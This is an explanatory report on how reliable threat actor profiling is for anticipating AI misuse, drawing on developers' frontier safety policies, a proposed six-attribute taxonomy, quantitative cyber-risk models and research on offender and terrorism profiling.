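# How reliable is threat actor profiling for anticipating AI misuse?

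## What is threat actor profiling, and what would show that it works?

Threat actor profiling sorts people and groups who might deliberately cause harm into types, by what they want, what they can do and how they organise. Computer security teams and government departments use it to decide which attackers to prepare for. Related practices include offender profiling, in which detectives infer an unknown criminal's characteristics from evidence of the crime, and counter-terrorism work in which psychologists and police look for signs that a person may be about to turn violent. Companies that build advanced AI have taken up threat actor profiling because a model that helps a student with microbiology might also help someone make a weapon, and how much it helps depends a good deal on what that person could already do.

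A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, can't withdraw them or monitor their use once people have downloaded them. With a limited budget for testing and safeguards, it must decide before release whom to prepare for. A lone novice may need the model to explain everything, in which case tests with untrained volunteers would be informative. A criminal gang may already have the tools and mostly want speed. A state has its own scientists and may gain little from explanations, but it could gain from running thousands of copies at once. If the developer prepares for the wrong actor, it may carefully test something that hardly matters.

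Zhang's (2026) master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, works through two cases of this kind. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone for several months with access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a gang of five with rented infrastructure, between $50,000 and $1 million, little knowledge of its targets and a plan that runs for less than a week. The researcher already has most of the relevant knowledge, so Zhang suggests that evaluators recruit people with doctorates and set them planning tasks. The gang lacks knowledge, so evaluators should test whether the model speeds up research on targets. If evaluators rated both simply as "moderately capable", they would miss this difference and probably run the same test for each.

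### Actors, profiles and threat models

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm, in this report, by using AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions of *threat actor* in its glossary. One covers any individual or group posing a threat, while another requires the capability to do harm. The wider definition is better for AI because the people who worry developers most are often those who lack the capability now and might get it from a model.

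An actor profile describes a type of threat actor by attributes such as motive, skill, money and organisation. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists questions that go into a threat model: what the AI system can do, what the actor does with it, and what kinds of actor might be involved. The profile is therefore one part of the threat model, and an analyst can identify the right route but be wrong about who will take it.

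It is useful to separate motive, capability and opportunity within a profile. The trade publication SecurityWeek describes a "threat triangle" of capability, opportunity and intent, which a former soldier carried over from rules of engagement into intelligence work. The UK's Government Security Group, in *Sourcing a threat assessment*, also separates motivation (such as money or ideology) from intent (gaining access to particular data). Each element needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can measure capability in a laboratory, and a developer partly controls opportunity by deciding who can use the model. Motive is much harder to observe. All six attributes in Zhang's scheme concern capacity, and motive appears only in the prose beside the two examples. Without the word "radicalised", the researcher's profile would fit many graduate students who will never hurt anyone.

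Uplift is the increase in what an actor can do with an AI system, compared with the tools available without it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Nobody had compared the chatbots with an ordinary search engine, so the exercise could not show that AI had added anything. TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures) are the ways an attacker operates, and NIST's *Tactics Techniques and Procedures* entry orders them from the broadest description of behaviour to the most detailed. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of these tactics and techniques and the groups that analysts have seen using them.

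### Five uses, and five kinds of success

People use profiles for at least five jobs, and a profile that does one of them well may be useless for another.

An evaluator designing a test uses the profile to choose the participants, equipment, time and budget. The profile works if the test results resemble what people who fit it could do with the model outside the laboratory, whether or not any such person exists or carries out an attack.

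Screening users is more demanding. A developer deciding which accounts to refuse or investigate needs a profile that identifies most of the people who intend harm without flagging too many who do not. A mistake here affects a particular person, such as a vaccine researcher who loses access to a tool.

Attribution means identifying who carried out an attack. An analyst succeeds by naming the right actor, and ideally a confession, trial or leak later confirms it. Attribution can also be partial. As Goldstein and Sastry note, investigators can sometimes trace an attack to an internet address but no further. The groups in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue are similarly ambiguous. MITRE defines a group as a cluster of activity under a common name, and warns that different organisations' clusters may overlap and disagree.

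Defenders also use profiles to decide how to allocate their defences. The UK government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence in Government* (2019) criticises older assessments that grouped attackers together as "Organised Crime Groups" or spent effort on groups such as radio enthusiasts. It advises departments to study particular groups that have both the capability and the motivation to attack them. This matters because the same tool does more damage in some hands than in others, a point that *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes about AI capabilities. Profiling would be successful if a department suffered less damage than it would have by spending the same money under a simpler rule, such as repairing the most commonly exploited weaknesses first. Such a rule is hard for profiling to beat because, according to the same UK guide, most groups use commercially available,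 detectable attacks. If a gang and a state would exploit the same weakness, the defender can repair it without knowing which of them to expect.

Forecasting is the most demanding use of profiling because it means predicting who will attack, how often, and to what effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks risk down into the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Suppose an analyst assumes 200 gangs, five attempts each per year, a 2 per cent chance of success, and $50,000 lost per success. The forecast is 20 successful attacks and $1 million in losses a year. If there are really 600 such gangs, the forecast is a third of what it should be, even if the chance of success was measured carefully. The paper comes with advice not to use its exact numbers, which seems right given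 how little anyone knows about the number of actors and how often they attack. A forecast succeeds if the forecaster wrote it down beforehand and it proved more accurate than a plain extrapolation of past attacks.

### Measuring success

The first test of profiling is whether different analysts reach the same profile from the same file. If one writes "novice" and another writes "expert", the profile depends on who wrote it. Suppose two analysts sort 100 past incidents into those two categories and agree on 80. Two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, counts only the agreement beyond chance: (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. Written definitions for each tier should help, but they do not remove the problem. Zhang places the lone researcher in an AI skill tier meant for people who run and control their own copy of a model,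 but describes the researcher as having hardly any experience beyond consumer interfaces, which would fit the tier below.

Agreement is not truth, of course. For that, someone has to compare judgements with outcomes. Imagine that 1,000 people use a model, that 100 of them are misusing it, and that a developer marks accounts as suspicious with the help of a profile:

| | Marked as suspicious | Not marked |
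|---|---|---|
| Misusing the model (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless (900) | 90 | 810 |

The base rate, which is how common misuse is across all accounts, is 10 per cent. Sensitivity, the share of misusers that the developer catches, is 80 per cent. The false positive rate, the share of harmless accounts wrongly marked, is 90 out of 900, or 10 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all accounts judged correctly, is 89 per cent. A developer that marked nobody would catch no misusers and still be 90 per cent accurate, so a high accuracy figure on its own is almost meaningless when most people are harmless. Even with a false positive rate of 10 per cent, more than half of the marked accounts (90 of 170) are harmless, and that share grows as misusers become rarer.

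Discrimination and calibration apply to judgements expressed as scores or probabilities. Discrimination is how well a judgement separates the cases that turn out to be threats from those that do not. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A judgement can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose three of ten gangs attack in a given year. An analyst who gave every gang a 30 per cent chance has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because the forecast does not show which gangs to watch. An analyst who gave the three attackers 90 per cent and the other seven 60 per cent has ranked them perfectly, but those probabilities imply about seven attacks. Many real assessments cannot be checked in this way. The Government Security Group recommends that a threat assessment rate each actor from very low to very high, but until someone attaches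 a probability to "high", events cannot show that the rating was wrong.

### Why a correct description may predict nothing

Describing attackers means finding what people who attacked had in common, while predicting attacks means estimating how many people with those traits will attack. Suppose ten people in a city of 100,000 have carried out attacks, and nine of them had a technical education and a grievance against an employer. That description is accurate, but if 5,000 residents fit it, 4,991 of them have attacked nobody.

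Research on terrorism has run into this difficulty. The TRAP-18 is a checklist of 18 warning signs and background characteristics for assessing people who might commit terrorist violence. Guldimann and Meloy (2020) review the evidence for it in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*. Meloy developed the checklist, and the two warn of bias when developers study their own instruments. In one study, judges applied the list to 22 people who had carried out attacks in Europe. The judges agreed very well (a mean kappa of 0.895), and most of the attackers who had acted alone showed 13 of the 18 indicators. But the study included only terrorists, so it could not show how many harmless people would also fit the list. Guldimann and Meloy acknowledge that its results measure only how well the list fits real attackers.

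*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared records of 125 lone-actor terrorists with survey answers from 2,108 members of the public. Some indicators, including exposure to extremism and attitudes that support violence, were more common among the terrorists, but stressful circumstances were more common among the public. An analyst who had studied only terrorists could have noticed how many were under strain, added strain to the profile, and made the profile worse. Clemmow and colleagues concluded that no single factor "predicts" violent extremism.

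Profiling sometimes fails even to describe attackers. The National Institute of Justice reports that a US Secret Service study of school shootings found no accurate or useful profile of the attacker, although most attackers had done something beforehand that worried other people. The U.S. Secret Service (2019) examined 41 more incidents and again found no profile.

Attribution is yet another kind of inference, since it links a past attack to whoever carried it out. An analyst may recognise a group by its TTPs every time and still not know when or whom it will attack next.

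### What other fields can and cannot teach

Policing, intelligence and computer security have longer records than AI misuse does, and researchers know the outcomes of some of their cases. Those records are relevant because the task is similar enough. People with patchy information about an adversary assign it to a type and use the type to predict its behaviour. Failures in these fields probably carry over to AI misuse better than successes do, because experienced profilers have a crime scene to work from and AI developers don't. If the profilers do badly, it would be surprising for developers to do well, but success by the profilers would be weaker evidence that developers can succeed too.

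Offender profiling starts from a known crime. The offender left traces, and an arrest may eventually show whether the profile was right. A threat model for an unreleased AI system is written before any crime has happened. There may never be an offender, so the analyst may never learn whether the model was wrong. Zhang makes a similar complaint about ATT&CK, which organises what attackers have done, whereas work before release concerns people who "have not yet acted".

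The gap is narrowing in computer security. Version 20 of the catalogue, dated October 13 in MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), lists 182 groups and 61 campaigns, along with new AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The UK government also advises departments to study attackers who have succeeded before, because they are likely to return. Analysts of biological attacks have far fewer past cases, and a lone attacker who dies or goes to prison does not return. Evidence from cybersecurity is therefore a better guide to AI-assisted hacking than to AI-assisted weapons.

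Without a record, analysts tend to assume that adversaries will misuse a system as they themselves would, which Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring. They also recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was instead criminals who used encryption to hide what they were doing.

AI also complicates profiling because the tool changes the user's skill, which a detective profiling a burglar can usually treat as fixed. A developer that classes someone as a novice is describing what that person can do without the model, but it needs to know what they could do with it. A skill tier assigned before a model's release may therefore be out of date soon after.

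Finally, a useful warning can prevent the attacks that would have shown it was right. Guldimann and Meloy separate prediction from prevention, and compare threat assessment to public health, where doctors protect vulnerable people without trying to predict which of them will fall ill. If a developer expects gangs to misuse a model in a certain way and blocks that misuse, the attacks may never happen, and a sound forecast will look like a false alarm. To tell the two apart, someone has to record the forecast in advance and count blocked attempts as well as successful attacks.

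## How do AI developers categorise likely misusers?

By April 2026, twelve AI developers had published a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities that would lead the company to add safeguards to a model or hold it back. Zhang collected the phrases in all twelve policies that describe who might misuse a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Most are only a few words long. Two of the companies have since published newer documents, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The comparison below uses these where they describe an actor, and Zhang's quotations otherwise.

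| Developer and date of policy | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A "moderately skilled actor", such as a person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree; a "well-resourced team" | No actor (as of April 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
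| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta, April 2026 | Actors of low, moderate or high skill, including small cells and well-resourced groups | No attacker, only a comparison with a month's work by expert teams |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | A medium-skilled actor (such as one with a "STEM education") or an expert with a PhD | Anyone from a low-skilled actor to a well-resourced expert |
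| OpenAI, May 2026 | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background; an expert | "Small organizations"; no actor in the highest tier |

Companies define skill levels differently. Someone with a bachelor's degree in biology has only a basic technical background by Anthropic's definition and would probably count as a novice by OpenAI's, but Microsoft gives a STEM education as its example of medium skill. If one company reported that its model gives little help to novices, and another reported the same for medium-skilled actors, both could have tested people with the same background.

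Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, describes the attacker most specifically of the seven. It gives the attacker's education, time and money, which is nearly enough detail to design a test. Several of the others use "well-resourced", which could mean a million dollars or a billion. Zhang found that the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe the actor in either field. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published this kind of information, even though they can't correct a wrong guess after releasing a model.

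### How the descriptions have changed

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons. By April 2026, according to Zhang's quotations, the company's example was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The July version refers to a well-resourced team, which according to a footnote could be a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. This version is more useful for designing tests because it specifies a budget, a level of qualification and the kind of specialist the model would have to replace.

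OpenAI's changes have gone in two directions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the "High" cyberattack threshold from OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches this threshold by removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, and no attacker is mentioned. In the 2026 document, OpenAI kept most of that wording but added that the help goes to small organisations. In the tier above, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws "without human intervention", so there is no actor to describe.

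OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model had reached that tier, the "Critical" cyber threshold of the older framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A skill tier tells a developer little about who could misuse such a model, since the user may need hardly any skill, but motive and access still matter. These definitions may change again, because OpenAI had already announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to suit more capable models.

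### Scales from computer security

Developers did not have to start from nothing. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a report on protecting model weights from theft, which grades attacks by five levels of operational capacity:

1. amateur attempts
2. opportunistic efforts by professionals
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
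5. top-priority operations by the most capable institutions

RAND considers the number of people and their knowledge, equipment, money and time. Zhang reports that at level 2, for example, RAND imagines one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that the levels grade operations rather than organisations. An intelligence service might run a level 5 operation against one target and a much cheaper one against another, so an analyst who correctly names the attacker still has to guess how much effort the attacker will put in.

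Google DeepMind uses the RAND levels when it considers how closely to guard its models. It reasons that the people who would gain the most help with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources, and are therefore unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at RAND's level 3. This reasoning assumes that the people who steal a model are the same people who use it to make weapons. But a criminal syndicate could steal the weights and sell them or put them online, so a weapon-maker could get them without being able to steal them.

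STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format in which companies and governments exchange information about attackers. It has twelve types of threat actor, such as criminal, hacker and terrorist, seven levels of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic", and seven roles, including director, sponsor and malware author. The roles help distinguish members of a group, since the person who pays for an attack may know nothing about computers. But analysts use these terms mainly as labels on shared reports. An evaluator who reads that an actor is "advanced" doesn't learn how many weeks or dollars to allow for in a test.

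Neither scale covers how AI changes what attackers can do. *Threat Models* (2024), a chart from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, shows how AI might help attackers with different levels of expertise. A technical person who is not a security expert might become able to run a whole attack. A cybercrime organisation might reach better-defended targets, or send tailored phishing messages in bulk. A state might find new kinds of attack, or run many more of the attacks it already uses. A test that only measures whether people learn new skills from a model would miss these gains in scale, which could be most of what an experienced group wants.

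### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang tries to replace labels such as "medium-skilled" with six attributes that an evaluator can set separately. Each has five tiers, except infrastructure, which has four. The last column of the table profiles an invented group of six people who want to extort money from mid-sized companies.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Example group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Uses existing interfaces; runs its own copy of a model; builds workflows around models; alters the weights; makes breakthroughs | Tier 3: can chain a model to other software |
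| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed; knows concepts and can follow protocols; can plan an approach; works and troubleshoots independently; has intuitive mastery | Tier 2: has read about intrusions but never carried one out |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people; about 4–12 with an informal leader; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 under central command; 100 or more with institutional memory | Tier 2: six friends, one of whom tends to decide |
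| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; purpose-built facilities under its own control; large-scale facilities | Tier 1: laptops and ordinary cloud accounts |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more | Tier 2: $30,000 |
| Time horizon | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer | Tier 3: three weeks |

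The scheme allows 12,500 different profiles, though many are implausible, such as an institution with more than a hundred members and less than $1,000. Separate attributes let evaluators change one and keep the rest, whereas skill, money and organisation rise together on a single scale like RAND's.

Under the profile above, test participants should have a general technical education and some experience of building with AI, but no professional experience of breaking into systems. They should work in teams of about six, over several sessions spread across three weeks. Each team should have up to $30,000 for model use and commercial tools and be free to automate its work, but should not retrain the model or use a university's restricted systems. Zhang also recommends giving participants time to get used to the test environment, because a real attacker would already know its own equipment. Without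 a profile, an evaluator might instead test one computing student with a chatbot for an afternoon.

Money and time also determine how many times a team can try. If a model completes a task on 5 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 23 per cent in five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵) and over 99 per cent in a hundred. The model is therefore a nearly reliable tool for a group that can afford a hundred attempts and recognise the one that worked, but not for a group that gets caught after the third. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models did better on cyber tasks when testers paid for them to process more text, so a low-budget evaluation may underestimate what a moderately well-funded attacker could do.

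A full test of this kind would be expensive because ten teams of six working for three weeks is 180 person-weeks, not counting a comparison group without AI. Most evaluators will run a smaller test, but they can at least use the profile to see what they have left out.

The test would change again if one of the six had worked as a professional penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems. The evaluator would need an experienced participant on each team, and would mainly want to measure how much faster or more widely the group could attack. The scheme fits this group awkwardly because it assigns everyone a single tier for domain knowledge, and it isn't obvious whether five beginners and a professional belong in tier 2 or tier 4. STIX handles such a group better because it has separate roles.

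### The case for stating the actor

Zhang's main argument is that nobody can interpret a test result, or compare it with another, without knowing which actor the evaluators had in mind. Uplift is the improvement over what an actor could do without the model, and that starting point varies between actors. If one laboratory found that its model doubled the success rate of undergraduates, and another found that its model improved the work of PhD biologists by a tenth, it would be a mistake to conclude that the first model was more dangerous. The undergraduates may have gone from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and a small improvement may matter much more for people who are already close to a working weapon.

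Zhang cites ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct as a precedent. Scores from six major agencies correlate at between 0.38 and 0.71, and 38 per cent of the divergence arises because the agencies chose to measure different things, which an investor who sees only the scores would not know.

Zhang therefore wants developers to publish complete profiles in their safety policies and to explain in each model's documentation how its tests matched those profiles. An outside body would check both and keep a public register. The proposal is based on pre-analysis plans in medicine and economics, in which researchers commit to a method before they see any results. Without such a commitment, a developer that found its model helped experts but not novices could decide after testing that its concern had always been novices.

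One objection to a shared scheme is that it would force developers to agree when they have good reasons to worry about different people. Zhang replies that it would only make their disagreements visible, which seems right. The argument for disclosure is strong, but it is less clear that disclosure needs Zhang's tiers. A report that describes its participants as twenty second-year biology students with eight hours and $500 of model credits can already be compared with others. The tiers would mostly help with indexing a large collection of such reports and reminding evaluators of attributes they had forgotten.

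The argument also supports only one use of profiles, designing tests. It is an empirical question whether the tiers divide attackers in a way that matters, and so far Zhang's evidence comes from existing literature. The money tiers draw on the costs of past attacks, including a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time tiers combine 272 American terrorism cases with figures on how long hackers stay inside a network before being detected. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism cases measure preparation before an attack, while the hacking figures measure what happens after a break-in. The money and time figures describe earlier attackers, most of whom had no help from AI. Zhang did not sort past cases by tier to check whether higher-tier attackers succeeded more often or did more damage.

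Zhang assessed the scheme against a published list of thirteen conditions for a finished taxonomy and judged that it met them. One condition is that tiers within an attribute should not overlap, yet a group of four people fits both of the two lowest organisational tiers. Zhang's own example of a criminal gang is also inconsistent. The gang has "intermediate" fluency with AI in the description but "advanced" sophistication in the profile, and its rented infrastructure appears in the tier for facilities that a group controls itself. Analysts who did not invent the tiers may well agree even less about where a given group belongs.

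Zhang deliberately left out motive, aiming to classify the capacities that would help someone do harm with AI. This is reasonable for designing tests, because evaluators cannot recruit volunteers who really intend to hurt people, although a paid volunteer may give up sooner than a fanatic would. Leaving out motive is a serious gap for forecasting, which depends on how many of the people who fit a profile want to cause harm.

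### From profiles to estimates of risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, presents nine scenarios, each of which combines a RAND level with a type of target and a method of attack. They range from phishing by level 1 amateurs to espionage by level 5 states. The researchers calculate the expected annual loss for each scenario by multiplying four factors (actors, attempts, chance of success and damage).

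They estimate an attack's chance of success from its steps, using the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK and assuming that the attacker must succeed at every step. Under this assumption, modest help throughout an attack can matter a good deal. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance at each, having passed the one before, the overall chance is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. An AI model that raised the chance at each step to 70 per cent would more than double the overall chance, to about 17 per cent.

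To estimate what AI adds, the researchers first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to set a value for every factor, assuming attackers get no real benefit from AI. They then asked cybersecurity experts how the values would change if attackers had a model able to solve a particular hacking task from a standard test. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. Even for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies by level 3 groups, the full exercise came to 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a justification. The experts discussed their first answers, then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented experts.

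The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities (actors, attempts and damage) than about probabilities. Only the disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 1, as the researchers point out. The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but their quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Their estimates of total risk could differ from the human experts' by more than a factor of ten. The method thus seems weakest at estimating the number of actors, which is where an actor profile should be most useful.

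Current AI, which here means the best models of October 2025, increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and it did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. The first of these findings deserves little weight. The researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make no real difference, so it is not surprising that AI made a difference in most of the rest. The second is more interesting because it contradicts the common assumption that novices gain most, but it rests largely on the simulated experts. (Trials with human novices provide better evidence on that assumption.)

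A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the guesses. If 1,000 novices each make 0.1 attempts a year, with a 1 per cent chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, their 100 attempts would lead to an expected loss of $1 million a year. If ten expert groups each make two attempts a year, with a 30 per cent chance of success and $5 million of damage per success, their 20 attempts would lead to an expected loss of $30 million a year. On these figures, a defender should worry mainly about the experts.

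Then a new model raises the novices' chance of success to 10 per cent and leaves the experts' chance unchanged. The loss from novices rises to $10 million, which is still only a third of the loss from experts. But the figure of 1,000 novices was a guess, and the table shows what happens if it is ten times too high or too low.

| Number of novices | Annual loss at 1% success | Annual loss at 10% success |
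|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.1 million | $1 million |
| 1,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $100 million |

With 100 novices, the new model makes little difference. With 3,000, the expected harm from novices equals that from experts, and with 10,000 it is more than three times as great. The four factors are multiplied together, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer equally, but large errors are more plausible in some factors than in others. Researchers can estimate the chance of success by experiment, at least roughly, and it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Nobody has a comparable way to count the people who might attempt an attack if it became easier, and a reasonable range for that number could easily span a factor of a hundred. The figure of 0.1 attempts a year is almost as uncertain. A perfect trial of how much AI helps novices would therefore determine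 which column of the table to use, but not which row.

The factors may also change together. If a model makes attacks easier, more people will probably try them. If the tenfold increase in success also attracted another 2,000 novices, their expected loss would rise from $1 million to $30 million, but an analyst who held the number of actors fixed would have predicted $10 million. Rare disasters can similarly lead analysts to underestimate the average damage. If one novice success in a thousand caused $1 billion of damage instead of the usual $1 million, the average damage per success would roughly double, and analysts could go years without seeing such a case.

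Multiplying from a baseline does not work for attackers who do not yet exist. The researchers excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, and they acknowledge that any attack that does not happen today is hard to model. If no amateurs currently attempt such attacks, the baseline is zero, and zero multiplied by any uplift is still zero. An analyst who thinks AI will bring in a new kind of attacker has to choose an absolute number of them without past cases to base it on.

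## Has offender profiling predicted who commits crimes?

An offender profiler predicts what kind of person committed a crime, usually from material the police have collected, such as photographs, detectives' reports and post-mortem results. The profile may cover the offender's age, job, criminal record, personality or home area. Detectives use it to narrow a list of suspects or decide how to question one. Some profilers rely on training and intuition, while others use statistics about people who committed similar crimes.

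The police have taken this advice seriously. *The Criminal Profiling Illusion* (Snook, Cullen and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate from the 1990s that twelve FBI profilers were advising on about 1,000 cases a year, and a survey of 184 British police officers in which 83 per cent said profiling had been useful. Snook and colleagues still think the police should stop using profiles until there is better evidence for them.

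### Consistency and homology

Profilers rely on two assumptions, which Alison, Bennell and colleagues call consistency and homology in *The Personality Paradox in Offender Profiling* (2002). Consistency means that an offender behaves similarly from crime to crime, or at least varies less than different offenders do. Homology means that people who commit crimes in similar ways have similar backgrounds. If a burglar always picks the lock, detectives can use that habit to link his crimes. But they can't infer his age or job from it unless burglars who pick locks tend to be similar in age or occupation.

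Some evidence suggests that offenders behave consistently across their crimes. Alison and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which Green, Booth and Biderman compared 15 burglaries on 14 features, such as the point of entry and the value of the stolen property, and correctly assigned 14 of the burglaries to the three burglars responsible. In 2002 Bennell and Canter found that commercial burglars were consistent in where they chose to offend, but much less so in how they got in and what they took, which depend heavily on the building. In 2007 Bateman and Salfati looked for consistency across serial killers' crimes and found none, even when they defined consistency generously.

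Homology, the idea that offenders who behave similarly during a crime also resemble each other in other ways, has done much worse. *Is Offender Profiling Possible?* (Mokros and Alison, 2002) studied 100 British men who had raped strangers and found no link between a man's behaviour in the attack and his age, social background or previous convictions. Mokros and Alison suggest that circumstances may have hidden a relationship, since an attack indoors differs from one outdoors, and that some behaviours may be more informative than others.

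A few behaviours seem informative. Davies and colleagues found that rapists who destroyed or removed semen had almost four times the odds of a previous conviction for a sexual offence (an odds ratio of 3.96). If 10 per cent of rapists who did not take this precaution had such a conviction, the odds ratio implies that about 31 per cent of those who did would have one. That is a large difference, but both figures are below 50 per cent, so a profiler who has to answer yes or no should still answer "no conviction" in both cases, just as they would without the evidence. When Davies and colleagues combined several behaviours, their predictions were in most cases not much better than those from base rates alone.

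Alison and colleagues think the problem is an outdated theory of personality. Many profilers assume that someone who commits a violent crime is aggressive in the rest of life too. But in psychological studies from the 1920s and 1930s, behaviours that supposedly expressed the same trait rarely correlated at more than .30, which accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation. An offender may instead have used violence because the victim resisted, or left early because a car pulled up outside.

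Analysts face the same difficulty when they infer an attacker's skill from an attack on a computer network. A crude phishing email may come from a beginner or from an expert who knows that a crude email is enough.

### Do offenders fall into types?

The best-known typology in offender profiling, which the FBI developed from interviews with offenders, divides murderers into organised and disorganised. Organised murderers plan the crime and, according to the theory, also function well in ordinary life, while disorganised murderers do neither. The FBI's *Crime Classification Manual* later listed more than 200 categories of murder, rape and arson, but acknowledged that nobody had systematically validated them.

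Canter, Alison and colleagues (2004), in *The Organized/Disorganized Typology of Serial Murder*, tested the division on 100 murders by 100 American serial killers. They recorded which of 39 behaviours occurred in each murder, then used a statistical method called multidimensional scaling to map the behaviours, placing those that often occurred in the same murder close together. Two real types would appear as two separate groups on the map, but Canter and colleagues found no such groups. Most of the murders shared a set of organised behaviours, and disorganised behaviours were much rarer. Calling a serial killer "organised" may well be accurate, but it does little to distinguish that killer from the others.

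A second typology, by Holmes and Holmes, had a similar problem. Canter (2004), in *An empirical test of Holmes and Holmes serial murder typology*, found that the features of its "power or control" type occurred in more than half of 100 murders and so did not mark out a distinct type. The study found limited support for parts of some other types. Types found in one place may also not apply in another. *Adopting the bottom-up approach and cluster analysis* used a statistical procedure to group the murders instead of starting from a theory. It found two groups of serial killers in North America and two in Europe, but the groups' features differed between the continents.

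AI developers could test their skill tiers in the same way, by checking whether the features of each tier occur together in recorded cases of misuse. If most misusers turned out to be "moderately skilled", the label would be accurate but nearly useless for telling them apart.

### Are profilers more accurate than other people?

Even if the theory behind profiling is wrong, experienced profilers might still have learned to predict well. Researchers have tested this by giving people the file of a solved case, asking them multiple-choice questions about the offender, and comparing their answers with those of the police officer who investigated the crime.

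*Taking Stock of Criminal Profiling* (Snook, Eastwood and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 130 articles on profiling and found only four studies of this kind that could be combined. One of its two analyses compared profilers and experienced investigators with everyone else, such as students and psychologists. The correlation between belonging to the expert group and being accurate was .24 overall, where zero would mean no difference. It was .10 for physical attributes, .00 for behaviour during the offence, −.06 for the offender's thought processes and −.09 for social history and habits. The overall correlation was larger than the correlation for any category, perhaps partly because some experiments also calculated an overall score from a separate set of questions.

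Moving the investigators into the comparison group raised the profilers' overall advantage to a correlation of .32, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .10 to .54. If half of all predictions were correct, a correlation of .32 would mean that profilers were right 66 per cent of the time and the comparison group 34 per cent. The interval would run from 55 per cent against 45 to 77 per cent against 23. These percentages are misleading if the true share of correct predictions is far from half, and the gaps in the experiments were much smaller.

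Richard Kocsis, a forensic psychologist in Australia, did most of this research with colleagues. In *Validities and Abilities in Criminal Profiling*, Bennell, Jones and colleagues (2006) calculated the share of questions each group answered correctly. The table gives the results of the two experiments that included profilers, with the number of participants in brackets.

| Group | 2000 experiment (one crime) | 2004 experiment (a series of crimes) |
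|---|---|---|
| Profilers | 46% (5) | 70% (3) |
| Psychologists | 42% (30) | not tested |
| Students | 40% (31) | 59% (21) |
| Police officers or detectives | 39% (35) | 49% (13) |
| Fire investigators | not tested | 54% (12) |
| Psychics | 38% (20) | not tested |

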